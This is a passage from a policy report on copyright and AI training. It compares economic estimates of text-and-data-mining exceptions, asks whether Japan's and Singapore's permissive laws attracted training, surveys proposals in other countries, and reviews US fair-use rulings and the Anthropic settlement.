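The survey published with the model has a similar weakness. It found that 19 per cent of businesses used specialised mining tools, and Public First estimated from this that more than a million British businesses used them. That is only possible if the 19 per cent applies to over five million businesses, most of which are people working alone, whom the survey excluded. Of the firms that used these tools, 39 per cent named legal risks of any kind as a barrier to using more AI. That is about 7 per cent of all the firms surveyed, compared with the 1 per cent in the official survey that named copyright.

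#### UK Day One's gains and losses

UK Day One, a think tank that later became the Centre for British Progress, produced much smaller figures. It estimated that a strict licensing requirement could cost Britain up to £182 billion over 20 years, while a broad exception could add about £132 billion. The trade association techUK used these figures to argue for an exception.

UK Day One's baseline must lie between the two policies, because one produces a loss and the other a gain. The difference between the strictest rule and the loosest is about £314 billion over 20 years, or an average of £16 billion a year. Public First's figure for a similar change in rules was £220 billion in a single year. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the effects would probably grow over time and later years often count for less in 20-year totals. But both came from supporters of looser rules, and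 a gap this large suggests they made very different assumptions.

#### Investment and output

*Estimating the impact of a TDM exception* (2025), which the technology trade association CCIA commissioned, has the narrower subject of investment in a single year. According to Advanced Television's *Copyright, AI regulation important to UK investment* (2025), Britain would receive £3.2 billion a year of AI investment related to mining if it had a commercial exception. That total includes investment that would have come without the exception. CCIA's *AI and copyright economic impact approach* (2025) sensibly recommends that policymakers make an "apples to apples" comparison, in which the costs and benefits relate to the same change in policy.

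Three organisations representing news and book publishers paid the consultancy Oliver & Ohlbaum to review studies by Public First, CCIA and the Centre for British Progress. The News Media Association's *Big Tech ‘Fantasy Economics’ Fails To Demonstrate Weakening UK Copyright Law Will* (2026) summarises the results. None of the studies estimated what the creative industries would lose, so none could show that the country would gain overall. The reviewers also objected that all three treated copyright as the main constraint on AI and gave too little attention to skills, energy and computing power.

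The first criticism is correct and serious, but it shows only that supporters of an exception had not proved a net gain. The publishers had not proved a net loss either. The association's chief executive, Owen Meredith, predicted "catastrophic consequences" for the creative and media sectors but did not quantify them.

#### The Lisbon Council's €942 billion

In the Meta-funded brief that the Lisbon Council published in September 2026, Biga estimated the effects of similar rules on the EU. The baseline was a law that requires a licence for everything, the opposite of Public First's baseline. Biga estimated that, compared with such a law, a completely unrestricted exception would add €1.2 trillion to the EU's GDP by 2035, and an exception with an opt-out for rights holders would add €942 billion, or €258 billion less.

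The EU already has an exception with an opt-out in Article 4, so the €942 billion is Biga's estimate of what the EU would lose by abolishing it. Most of this loss comes from the assumption that a licensing requirement would substantially slow AI development. If developers could buy collective licences cheaply, or if Europeans could keep using models trained elsewhere, the loss would be much smaller.

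Whether the opt-out looks like a loss or a gain also depends on the baseline. Public First modelled an exception similar to the EU's and presented it as a loss of £60 billion, because it was worse for AI than having no opt-out. Biga presented much the same rule as a gain of €942 billion, because it was better for AI than requiring licences.

### A worked estimate

A short calculation shows why such estimates vary so widely. It is illustrative, and covers only the benefit of moving AI training to Britain:

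**Gain = AI's added output × share that depends on training in Britain × share of that training that copyright law moves**

The last term is the share of training that would happen in Britain rather than elsewhere if the law allowed it. The first row of the table uses the government's range for 2030, with a round number in the middle. The percentages are invented, but each is defensible.

| | Low | Middle | High |
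|---|---|---|---|
| AI's added output | £55 billion | £100 billion | £140 billion |
| Share that depends on training in Britain | 2% | 5% | 20% |
| Share of that training that copyright law moves | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| **Gain in 2030** | **£55 million** | **£1 billion** | **£14 billion** |

The low percentages make sense if most businesses buy finished AI products from abroad, and if energy prices and access to chips determine where companies train models. The high ones are plausible if hospitals, banks and manufacturers need models trained on British material, and copyright is the main reason nobody trains them in Britain. The highest result is about 250 times the lowest. Each of the two percentages accounts for a factor of ten and AI's added output for only 2.5, so a better forecast of AI's total benefits would do little to settle the argument.

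The formula can also test Public First's result. To turn £510 billion into £220 billion, both percentages would have to be about 66, meaning that two-thirds of AI's benefits would depend on training in Britain and copyright law would determine the location of two-thirds of that training. This is very unlikely, because the government knows of no frontier training in Britain. Most of the loss Public First estimates probably comes from its other assumptions, such as late access to new models and less useful chatbots.

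The calculation leaves out some benefits, including those from mining that does not train a model, such as a bank's search for signs of fraud. It also leaves out the costs to rights holders. If an exception reduced the £84 billion output of the creative industries outside IT by 1.2 per cent, the loss would cancel the whole gain in the middle column.

### What researchers have measured

Academic studies avoid some of these problems by observing what people did under different rules. Handke, Guibault and Vallbé (2015), in *Is Europe Falling Behind in Data Mining?*, used publication records to compare academic research across countries. Data mining made up a significantly smaller share of research where it required rights holders' express consent. Among the countries that required consent, those with a stronger rule of law tended to have less data mining research, as we would expect if copyright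 was holding back researchers who obeyed it.

This is some of the best evidence that an exception can increase mining, although countries that require consent may differ in other ways that affect research. The evidence concerns universities before chatbots became common, and it cannot be used to estimate how much a commercial exception would add to GDP.

The British government also cited a 2017 study by Palmedo, in which technology and hardware firms in countries with fair use spent 5.25 per cent more on research and development than firms in countries with stricter rules. This too is a correlation, and countries with large technology industries may be more likely to adopt fair use.

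#### How creators respond

Other research has looked at the supply of new works. Unsplash, a website where photographers share pictures for free, released 25,000 images for AI training in 2020. Peukert and colleagues compared photographers whose pictures were in the collection with those whose pictures were not. The first group left the site more often and uploaded fewer new pictures, and professionals reacted more strongly than amateurs. The photographers had not been earning licence fees from the site, so their reaction may have had more to do with control or fairness than with lost income.

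*The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025) also reviews studies of competition from AI. On freelance websites, demand for translation, writing and graphic design fell after generative AI arrived, and so did freelancers' earnings. Demand for AI-related coding rose by 24 per cent. On an online art market, AI-generated images displaced some human artists but increased variety, quality and total sales. These studies measure the effects of AI, not of copyright exceptions. British freelancers compete with models trained in the United States, so a stricter British law on training might not bring back any of the lost work.

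#### A model that ranks the opt-out last

Peukert wrote that analysis for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, and used a mathematical model to compare four rules. In the model, the value of AI to its users is:

**A = θ(σ) × D × μ^m**

D is the stock of existing works. σ is the share of them that developers can use, and θ(σ) measures how well that share represents the whole. μ measures the supply of new works relative to the amount needed to keep the training data up to date, and is capped at 1. The exponent m determines how much users lose when the data becomes stale.

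An exception with no opt-out makes every work available, but creators receive nothing and produce less. If an opt-out is added, creators still produce less, and fewer works are available. A licensing market pays creators but covers fewer works, because negotiating with so many owners is expensive. A statutory licence makes every work available and pays for new ones, but it raises prices for users and requires some administration.

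| Rule | Total benefit to society per year |
|---|---|
| Statutory licence | $98.8 billion |
| Licensing market | $84.6 billion |
| Exception without an opt-out | $79.8 billion |
| Exception with an opt-out | $73.9 billion |

Peukert warns that these numbers illustrate how the model works and are not policy advice. The ranking can also change. If a statutory licence is expensive to run or AI companies face little competition from each other, the best royalty may be close to zero.

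The opt-out comes last because the model assumes that creators who opt out withdraw their works and earn nothing. Supporters of Article 4 expect at least some creators to opt out and then sell licences, which would pay for new works. The result is therefore a good argument against an opt-out that produces no licences, but a weaker one against opt-outs in general.

The statutory licence is the best rule for society in the model, but it is far from the best for creators. After paying the costs of making new works, they would keep $32.2 billion a year in the licensing market but almost nothing under the statutory licence, because the model sets the royalty just high enough to cover those costs. A creators' group could therefore accept all of Peukert's economics and still prefer to negotiate licences.

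### Market claims in the Like Company opinion

Judges also need economic evidence, because a court has to form a view of the market to apply the three-step test. Schrepel therefore went through the 239 points of Advocate General Szpunar's opinion in the Like Company case and listed every point where Szpunar made his own claim about prices, licensing, bargaining, web traffic or similar matters. A second person did the same without seeing the first list, and the two lists were then reconciled.

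Schrepel found 34 such points, of which 18 cited no source. The others cited legal scholarship, American court rulings, studies by EU bodies, press articles, and blog posts by Google and Cloudflare. Only one gave a statistic, on searches that end without a click. The figure came from a marketing website, and Szpunar noted that Google disputed it.

An uncited claim can still be true, and Schrepel accepts that several of these are standard economics. The count also gives equal weight to minor remarks and central premises. But some of the claims matter a great deal to the legal result. For example, whether free training harms rights holders unreasonably depends partly on how much licensing revenue they would lose, which nobody had measured. The training questions were hypothetical in this case, so the parties may have had little reason to produce figures about training.

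### Whether the evidence changed decisions

In Britain, the order of events suggests that economic estimates did not cause the reversal. Ministers began moving away from the opt-out in spring 2025, before CCIA, Public First or Peukert had published their figures. The unpublished cost-benefit analysis pointed towards weaker protection for the creative industries, but in March 2026 the government decided to keep the existing law. Either ministers had seen the results by then and did not follow them, or they decided without the most detailed study they had commissioned.

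The evidence helped justify waiting, because the government could truthfully say that nobody knew what an exception would cost or bring in. Parliament had passed Britain's research exception without knowing this either, though that was less risky because the exception was narrower and threatened less income. A government can therefore legislate without figures, but their absence is a more persuasive reason for delay when powerful groups also oppose the change.

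Australia's government did not treat expert advice as decisive either. The Productivity Commission advised it to wait, but it reopened the question anyway. Three months after Peukert's analysis, the European Parliament called for rights holders to be paid. That call is consistent with the analysis, but creators' groups had long been asking for payment.

More research could narrow some of the uncertainty. The British government has commissioned work on how creative businesses license their material to AI companies, and plans to ask AI companies how copyright affects them. Surveys are less useful for estimating how much AI training a new law would bring to a country, because companies that want an exception have a reason to say they would train there. Where companies have trained their models in the past is better evidence, since some countries have had permissive rules for years.

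## Whether permissive copyright law attracts AI training

Japan has let companies copy works for computer analysis since 2009, and Singapore since 2021. The available evidence suggests that neither country has attracted a large share of the world's AI training. This counts against the warning, made by ministers and companies in many countries, that developers will train wherever copyright law is loosest.

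### How the relocation argument works

The argument that permissive copyright law attracts AI training has three steps. First, a developer can train a model abroad by sending the dataset there and running the computers remotely. Second, each country's copyright law covers only the copying that happens there, so a British novelist generally can't use British law against copying in Texas. Third, the developer can still sell the finished model in the country whose law it avoided.

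Courts have given the third step some support. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that an image generator trained abroad was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because the model did not store them. Getty appealed. A law firm writing on Mondaq expects Hong Kong's courts to reach a similar conclusion unless there is technical evidence that a model has memorised images.

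If all three steps hold, a strict country loses the training without protecting its authors, since developers still use their works abroad and the resulting models still compete with them at home. This argument is serious, but people who use it usually conclude too much from it. A company needs only one suitable place to train. If the United States already provides one, the next country to loosen its law gains little unless it is also cheaper, safer or better supplied with chips. Even if a strict law keeps developers away, a permissive one may not be enough to attract them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's complaints about Australia concern strict law keeping developers away, but governments often cite them as evidence that permissive law attracts developers.

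### The other reasons for choosing a site

The UK government expects flexible copyright law to encourage model development, but adds that other factors matter. Electricity is one of the largest. A site that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so paying five US cents more per kilowatt-hour would add $438 million to its annual bill. Industrial electricity costs considerably more in Japan than in Texas, so a developer that moved to Japan to save on licences and reduce legal risk might spend the savings on electricity.

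Chips are scarce, and governments restrict where companies can send them. In January 2025 the US government announced limits on exports of advanced chips to most countries, including Singapore but not Japan. It withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply, but a developer planning a site for several years would have had to weigh the risk of such limits. Developers also need investors willing to pay for buildings and equipment years before seeing a return, and engineers who can keep thousands of chips working together. They prefer countries they trust, because they want to keep a model's weights away from thieves and hostile governments.

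Copyright law matters more to where developers train AI when other conditions are similar across countries. A permissive law could also make a project possible for a small domestic company that can't easily move, even if it never persuaded a foreign developer to come.

### What happened in Japan and Singapore

Stanford University's AI Index counts notable AI models by the country of the institutions that made them. For 2023 it counted 61 from the United States and three from Singapore, and Japan was not among the top ten countries. For 2024 it counted 40 from the United States and listed neither Japan nor Singapore.

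Computing power also appears to be concentrated in countries with no statute that expressly permits commercial mining. Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing performance in their global dataset in March 2025, and China about 15 per cent. American developers rely on fair use instead, and Stober and Dornis note that China's copyright law does not explicitly address mining. The leading developers did not move to Japan even though copyright owners have filed dozens of lawsuits against AI companies in the United States, and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay US$1.5 billion to settle one over pirated books.

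Japan has attracted large investments in data centres. In 2024 Amazon announced that it would spend ¥2.26 trillion on cloud infrastructure there by 2027, and Microsoft promised US$2.9 billion over two years, along with worker training and a research laboratory. Both companies emphasised demand for cloud and AI services. When OpenAI opened its first Asian office in Tokyo that April, it praised Japan's technological leadership and openness to innovation. These reasons would also apply under a much stricter copyright law, as the data centre deals in Australia showed.

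Some Japanese companies, including NTT and Preferred Networks, train language models in Japan. The country's copyright law may have helped them, but since 2024 the industry ministry has also paid part of the computing costs of selected developers. Foreign companies can use Japanese works without training in Japan, because books can be sent abroad as easily as datasets. In autumn 2026 the parent company of a major Japanese book wholesaler confirmed that it had sold Anthropic a large number of books, according to Japan Today's *Japan book wholesaler admits selling books to Anthropic*.

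Singapore's exception took effect while the country was restricting new data centres because of their demand for land and electricity. The government had paused approvals in 2019, and in 2023 it allocated a total of about 80 megawatts to four projects. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was designed for about fifteen times that total. Many data centre companies built across the border in Johor, Malaysia, which offered more land and power, although Malaysian copyright law has no specific exception for text and data mining.

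Commentators nevertheless credited the Singaporean law with attracting business. An opinion article in Asia IP presented the law as a model for the world and as a source of legal certainty that encouraged investment in AI training. An article by another law firm on Mondaq advised businesses in South-East Asia to consider copyright when choosing where to put their data centres. Both views are plausible, but investment announcements are better evidence of the law's effect than advice to investors.

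#### What the comparison cannot prove

Two countries are too few to isolate the effect of one law. Japan might have had even less training without its exception, and Singapore might have had more with a larger electricity supply. Singapore also had other policies to attract technology companies. The Dutch government's enterprise agency (RVO, 2026) describes five-year research plans meant to make Singapore a global innovation hub. The plan for 2016 to 2020 was under way before Singapore passed its mining exception.

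The data are also imperfect. Stanford's count records where an institution is based, which may not be where its computers are. Companies seldom publish the location of each training run, and figures for data centres usually combine training with running finished models. Fine-tuning is even harder to track, so a permissive law could have helped hundreds of small companies adapt existing models without adding any models to Stanford's list.

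Companies' stated reasons for choosing a location can understate or exaggerate the role of copyright. A company announcing an investment has little reason to mention copyright, since doing so might annoy local authors. The evidence shows that developers don't simply follow the loosest law, but it doesn't rule out that copyright affects some decisions.

### Second thoughts in Japan

Advocates of looser rules in other countries often described Japanese law as more permissive than it was. In 2023 a minister's remarks about Article 30-4 spread online as a declaration that copyright did not apply to AI training. Creative First, which publishes commentary favoring rights holders, complained that supporters of the AI industry had promoted the statement as an example for competing countries.

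The Agency for Cultural Affairs published its own interpretation on 15 March 2024, after discussions in a subcommittee of its advisory council, as Ueno explains in *'General Understanding' on AI and Copyright in Japan*. A draft received about 25,000 public comments. The guidance is not binding, and a court could disagree with it, but it gave companies a reason to be more careful.

It narrowed the exception mainly by noting that a developer can have two purposes at once. If one of them is to enjoy the expression in a work, Article 30-4 does not apply, even if the developer is also analysing data. A company therefore needs permission to fine-tune a model on one illustrator's pictures so that the model reproduces their creative features. It may not need permission if it only wants to imitate the illustrator's style, because copyright doesn't protect style. The two cases are hard to tell apart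 when the illustrator's pictures share distinctive details as well as a general look.

Article 30-4 does not require lawful access to the works used for training. Under the guidance, however, a developer that knowingly collects works from a pirate site is more likely to be responsible if its model later produces infringing material. Japan treats training and output separately, as the university technology association AXIES explains in its account of the guidance, so a picture can be unlawful even if the training was lawful.

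Parliament did not change the statute, and Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) still describes a broad exception with no opt-out. Japanese rights holders have become less willing to accept the exception. In October 2025 CODA, an association that fights piracy of Japanese anime, games and other content, asked OpenAI to stop using its members' works to train the Sora 2 video generator without permission. CODA argued that Japanese law generally requires permission in advance and that an opt-out could not replace that permission.

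The government responded in August 2026 with a draft code urging AI companies to explain how they collect training data. Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement* describes the code as an attempt to balance innovation with the protection of rights. *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* (V, 2026) reports that the government then adopted the code, but that the public was sceptical because it was not binding. In November, according to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), the government was planning to add penalties to its general AI law, which is separate from the Copyright Act.

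### Second thoughts in Singapore

Singapore's exception mentions machine learning, but lawyers and companies still disagreed about its scope five years later. Some argued that Parliament had not meant it to cover generative AI, which became popular only after the law passed. Others pointed out that the law permits copying only for data analysis, while developers of generative models also want to produce new text and images.

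Singapore's government rejected both arguments in *Public Consultation on Artificial Intelligence and Singapore's Intellectual Property Regime*, published in August 2026 by the Ministry of Law and the Intellectual Property Office of Singapore (IPOS). The paper explains that the restriction on purpose applies to the use of works during training, not to what people later do with the model. The exception therefore covers commercial generative models, but it does not excuse infringing outputs. The government still asked whether the statute needed more examples to make this clear.

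The Singapore Academy of Law, a body that promotes the legal profession and law reform, examined the exception in a report dated January 2026. Participants included people from Microsoft, media companies and the book publishers' association. The report's most awkward finding concerned the lawful access condition, the main protection for rights holders. The Copyright Act lists breaking a database's terms of use as an example of unlawful access. The Academy doubted that this example fits the general law, because a breach of contract is a private wrong and previous cases suggest that it is not unlawful in itself.

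If the Academy is right, a developer that breaks a publisher's terms might still be able to use the exception, though the publisher could sue for breach of contract. One proposed reform would expressly treat access in breach of a contract as unlawful. Parliament would then have to decide which contract terms counted, because the Act already voids terms that exclude or restrict data analysis. Singapore's Ministry of Law and IPOS asked about difficult cases, including a ban on crawling heavy enough to crash a website and a term that allows only personal use but doesn't mention analysis.

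The report also supported keeping technical safeguards voluntary, since technology changes faster than legislation. Singapore's government agrees, and does not treat robots.txt as binding. Japanese officials, by contrast, have given such restrictions some weight. Technology companies asked Singapore to loosen the exception further by letting data miners bypass paywalls and other access controls. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* reports that the government declined because this would undermine lawful access and the market for licensed training data.

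Neither government repealed its exception, and most of the changes they considered would help rights holders or clarify existing limits. If they had feared that developers would leave as soon as rules began to tighten, they would probably have avoided such changes.

### Countries that considered other models

Singapore's consultation paper places the country in the "global mainstream" but also groups it with Japan as broadly permissive, ahead of the United States and the EU. Kochetkov cites Sag and Yu (2024), who saw an emerging international balance in which countries recognise the value of mining but keep some copyright protection, partly because of competition over AI. However, governments strike that balance in quite different ways.

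| Place | Proposal | Would developers pay? | Connection with foreign rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | Commercial exception with an opt-out | Where a relevant licensing scheme exists | The government cited the EU, Japan and Singapore |
| India | Mandatory licence with no opt-out | Yes, after commercial launch | A government committee rejected a commercial mining exception |
| Brazil | Right to refuse, with exceptions for some non-commercial users | Yes, for commercial use | Payment to foreigners depends partly on how their countries treat Brazilians |
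| South Korea | Mining exception, and later a plan to use works first and pay afterwards | Under the later plan | The existing fair use clause resembles the American one |

Hong Kong made the most direct appeal to competition. In The Standard's *Copyright owners get to opt out amid AI law fears*, an official linked a broad copyright exception to the city's competitiveness in innovation. The Standard's *AI exceptions set for copyright laws* quotes the government as saying that covering commercial use matched practice in the EU, Japan and Singapore. Publishers wanted developers to ask permission first. Li (2025), in *Hong Kong eyes bill on AI copyright exception*, reports intense opposition from creative and media companies, including Sony Music.

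The proposal was narrower than the comparison suggests. According to LexBlog, developers would have to keep and disclose records of their sources, and the exception would not apply if a relevant licensing scheme were available. If collecting societies created schemes for books, music and images, the exception would cover only works that nobody was offering to license. The government had promised a bill in the first half of 2025, but HKU's *Text and Data Mining (TDM) Exception*, a guide for researchers, notes that no update had appeared after that year's last regular legislative meeting. The Asia Video Industry Association was still responding to the proposal in December (AVIA, 2025).

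India considered similar options and chose differently. A committee formed in April 2025 rejected both the free mining exceptions that technology companies favoured and the voluntary licensing that creators favoured, according to *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025), from the European Commission's IP Helpdesk. LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works* reports that it also rejected a broad extension of fair dealing. Under the proposed mandatory licence, developers would start paying only when they launched a commercial product, according to Free Press Journal's *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid Licensing Model* (2025), so a start-up could experiment before it had revenue.

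On 24 July 2026 the Delhi High Court refused the news agency ANI an interim injunction against OpenAI. Thyagarajan, in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, reports that Justice Amit Bansal provisionally found OpenAI's training to be fair dealing. The judge thought that requiring licences from many sources would make language models uneconomic to develop, and that an injunction would particularly harm models being developed in India. The ruling rests on the facts of ANI's case and does not prevent Parliament from requiring payment. But developers now have less reason to accept the proposed paid licence, since a court has suggested that they can already train for free. The committee's second paper was due by February 2026 but had still not been prepared in October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper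 overdue by months* (2026).

Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 that borrows much of its structure from the EU AI Act, but its copyright rules are much stricter than Article 4 of the EU copyright directive. Copyright owners could refuse the use of their works, and commercial developers would have to disclose the protected works they used and pay for them. The bill would also put pressure on other countries, because foreign owners living abroad would qualify for payment only if their own country offered Brazilians equivalent treatment. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, set up a special committee in 2025 to examine the bill.

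South Korea already has an open-ended fair use clause. Legislators proposed adding a mining exception in 2021, but Stober and Dornis report that it was unclear whether the exception would cover all generative training. In December 2025 a presidential AI committee suggested letting developers use works first and compensate owners later, which creators' groups opposed. Like a mining exception, that plan is meant to remove legal uncertainty for developers, but it would require them to pay.

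### Applying domestic rules to foreign training

A government can try to remove the advantage of moving training abroad by applying its rules to any model sold in the country. The EU did this in recital 106 of the AI Act, and Baroness Kidron proposed something similar in Britain. Such a rule works like a car safety standard, which applies wherever the car was built. Supporters argue that this is fairer to domestic developers, who otherwise have to obey a stricter law than their foreign competitors.

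Copyright rules are harder to enforce on imported AI models than safety rules are on imported cars. An inspector can test a car's brakes, but may not be able to tell from a finished model which articles its developer copied. The government therefore needs the developer to disclose what it copied, and probably needs some way to check the disclosure.

The rules can also conflict with another country's choices. Suppose a company in Tokyo trains on a French newspaper's articles after the newspaper has opted out, which may be lawful in Japan. If the EU bars the company from selling its model in Europe unless it respects the opt-out, the company will have to exclude the articles, make a separate European model or stay out of the market. Excluding the articles is likely to be cheapest, but then a European rule controls copying in Japan. If every government did the same, developers would have to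 follow the strictest version of each rule or keep track of dozens of versions. Other governments may also retaliate. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules the United States considered discriminatory.

The most practical objection to applying copyright law to AI training abroad is that companies might withdraw their products. The British government gave this as a reason for not extending its own law. The threat is more credible against a small market than against the EU, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice even though they train their models elsewhere.

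Another approach is to charge AI companies on their sales in the country without regulating copying done abroad. A company could not avoid the charge by moving its computers, and would not need to change its training data. But it might pay for works it had never used, and the government would still have to decide how to divide the money between domestic and foreign copyright owners. The charge would also look more like a tax than a copyright licence, which might make it easier to collect but weaken creators' claim to control their work.

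### What competition between countries changed

Competition between jurisdictions probably helped to loosen copyright law before generative AI. Singapore wanted to support its digital economy, and Hong Kong later used the Singaporean, Japanese and European laws as precedents. The concern was often to keep local researchers and companies competitive, which is a more plausible effect of permissive law than attracting the world's largest developers.

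There is much less evidence of a race to the bottom since ChatGPT's release. Britain and Australia refused to adopt a mining exception even though competing countries had permissive rules, although Australia later reconsidered. India's committee knew about exceptions that allow mining without payment, but recommended requiring payment. Japan tightened its interpretation of its copyright law. Stober and Dornis see general agreement that the law must not make it impossible to train generative AI, which is a much weaker form of convergence than every country adopting the loosest rule.

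Interest in making AI companies pay creators has spread, with proposals in India, Brazil and South Korea. These proposals are easier to explain as attempts to settle a domestic conflict between creators and AI companies than as competition for developers, because a country trying to undercut its rivals would not normally begin by charging developers. A proposal for payment is also still far from a working system.

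Relocation has therefore mattered mainly as an argument, which has worked better against new restrictions than for new exceptions. It did not save either British plan, but fear of losing products contributed to Britain's refusal to regulate AI training done abroad. In Delhi, concern for Indian AI development helped to defeat an injunction, and the court did not need evidence that any developer would move.

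## What courts, settlements and licences decided while legislatures waited

The US Congress has not written an exception for text and data mining or AI training, so judges have applied fair use, case by case, to copying that developers had already done. Meanwhile, companies and copyright owners have settled lawsuits and signed licences without knowing what the law would finally require. In Britain, where two governments proposed an exception and then dropped it, the main court case has depended on where the training took place.

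### The four fair use factors

A judge deciding whether unlicensed copying is fair use must consider:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose
- the nature of the work, since facts get less protection than fiction
- how much of the work the defendant copied
- the effect on the market for the work

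No formula combines the factors. AI developers usually copy whole works, which counts against them under the third factor unless a transformative purpose required it. Most of the argument is therefore about the first and fourth factors, and the fourth is difficult because judges disagree about which harms count. A chatbot that reproduces a novel clearly harms the novelist's market. It is less clear whether a judge should count the licence fee that the developer didn't pay, or "market dilution", in which AI-generated books flood the market and compete with the novelist's without copying anyone's wording.

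### Thomson Reuters v Ross

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in court opinions. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from those opinions. The ABA Journal reports that Thomson Reuters refused to license the headnotes to Ross because Ross was a competitor. Ross then hired a contractor to write roughly 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages graded by how well they answered it. The contractor's writers based many of the questions on headnotes.

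Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross closed in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit. Judge Stephanos Bibas largely refused to decide the case without a trial in 2023, then changed his mind in February 2025. He found that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its copying was not fair use. The first and fourth fair use factors favoured Thomson Reuters and the other two favoured Ross, according to Jenner & Block's *Court decides that use of copyrighted works in AI training*. Bibas counted harm to a market for legal AI training data. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, objected that Bibas had barely explained why Ross's copying differed from the copying users never saw that courts had allowed in earlier cases, such as Google's scanning of library books.

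The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the decision on 29 September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls this the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Ross had argued that its customers saw only public court opinions. As Brinsa (2026) explains in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, the judges looked beyond what customers saw to the product's purpose. Westlaw and Ross both used headnotes to help people find relevant law, which made Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best".

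Ross also pointed out that it had taken only 0.08 per cent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. That is about 22,000, roughly the number in Thomson Reuters' original claim. The judges instead considered whether Ross had needed them. Ross could have written its questions from about ten million free court opinions, but it used the headnotes because that was easier. The judges therefore decided the third factor against Ross on appeal, although Bibas had decided it in the company's favour.

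Both sides soon applied the ruling to chatbots. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, welcomed it on behalf of rights holders. Authors Alliance argued in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court had misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies protection to wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, overstated the ruling by reporting that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "an ordinary copyright case" and based the holding on Ross's plan to compete directly by using the headnotes for a very similar purpose.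 The judge also noted that Ross's system was not generative. A chatbot developer can argue that its product does far more than the novels and articles it was trained on, but a company that trains a legal chatbot on a legal publisher's summaries would find that harder.

### Bartz v Anthropic and Kadrey v Meta

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on generative models within two days of each other in June 2025. Both called training highly transformative, but they disagreed on most of the other important issues.

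In *Bartz*, three authors sued Anthropic, which had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries and had also bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Judge William Alsup found that training Anthropic's models was fair use, and so was scanning the books it had bought. He found that keeping the pirated copies in a permanent library was not fair use, whether or not Anthropic later trained on them. The authors had not claimed that the company's chatbot gave users infringing copies of their books.

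In *Kadrey*, thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on books from similar pirate libraries. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but wrote that training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances because of market dilution. The plaintiffs lost because they had barely argued market dilution and offered no useful evidence of it. The ruling on training applied only to those thirteen authors, and it left open a separate claim that Meta had shared pirated books with others while downloading them.

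The judges disagreed about piracy and about competition. On piracy, Alsup treated building a library as a separate use that needed its own justification. Chhabria considered the downloads together with the training they were for, so a transformative purpose could help excuse them. On competition, Alsup compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce competing books. Chhabria rejected the comparison because one person can use a model to produce countless competing texts in a fraction of the time it would otherwise take.

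| | Thomson Reuters v Ross | Bartz v Anthropic | Kadrey v Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Legal search engine | Language models | Language models |
| Was the use transformative? | Barely, if at all | Yes, for training | Yes |
| Does competition from non-copying output count as harm? | Not at issue | No | Yes, with evidence |
| Do lost training fees count as harm? | Yes, according to the trial judge | No | No |
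| Result | Not fair use | Training was fair use, but keeping a pirated library was not | Fair use on the evidence presented |

Judges Alsup and Chhabria both declined to count lost training fees, partly because doing so would be circular. A copyright owner loses a fee only if the law required the developer to pay one, which is what the judge has to decide.

### What the Anthropic settlement covered

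Alsup then allowed the authors to represent the owners of other books in the pirated collections. American law lets a court award between $750 and $150,000 for each work when infringement is deliberate. The final list had about 482,000 works, so Anthropic could have owed between $362 million and $72 billion after a trial. It agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 per work before lawyers' fees. Mills reports that the court approved the settlement in July 2026.

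Anthropic paid $3,000 per book for downloading and keeping pirated copies, and agreed to destroy the files. In return, the copyright owners gave up their claims over its past conduct involving the listed works, but did not license future training or give up claims over what its models produce. The $3,000 is therefore what one company paid to avoid a trial over piracy, and it is misleading to call it the price of training on a book.

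The settlement also did not decide whether training on lawfully acquired books is fair use. Alsup had already ruled that it was, but other judges do not have to follow his ruling, and no appeals court reviewed it because the parties settled.

The practical lesson for developers is nevertheless to buy a copy and scan it. A second-hand paperback costs a few dollars, and the author receives nothing from the sale. Anthropic's purchase of a large number of books from a Japanese wholesaler fits this approach. If other courts agree with Alsup, developers will know how to avoid most payments like the one his ruling led to, which was the largest to authors.

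Most of the pirated copies led to no payment. Some were duplicates, and the class also excluded books that nobody had registered with the U.S. Copyright Office in time. Registration is routine for large American publishers but much less common among self-published and foreign authors.

### The Copyright Office and the administration

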